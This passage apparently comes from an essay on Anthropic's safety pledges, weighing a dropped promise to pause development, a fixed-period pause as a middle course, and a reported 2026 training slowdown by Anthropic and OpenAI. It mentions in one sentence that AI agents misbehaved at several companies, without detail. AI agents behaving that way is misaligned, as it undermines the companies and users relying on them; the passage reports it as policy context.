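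The promise would also have applied only when Anthropic lacked the safeguards it considered necessary for its own model. It is hard to argue then that the responsible company has to stay ahead, because a company without adequate safeguards is itself being careless with that model. The argument works better for a company whose models are dangerous but still clearly safer than everyone else's.

Anthropic could also have taken a middle course by promising to pause for a fixed period, such as three months, and resume if no competitor joined it. This would have limited the loss while giving governments and other companies a clear signal, which ambiguous test results had failed to provide. The promises it retained, to wait when it is well ahead or when its competitors are safer, do not cover the case where several companies are about equally advanced.

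After AI agents misbehaved at several companies in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra. No rule required Anthropic to do so. The slowdown fits neither reading well. The first suggests that competition rules out all restraint, and the second tends to cast doubt on whether a company could slow down even briefly without serious harm to itself. But the two companies chose how much to slow and for how long, and neither had promised to do it again.
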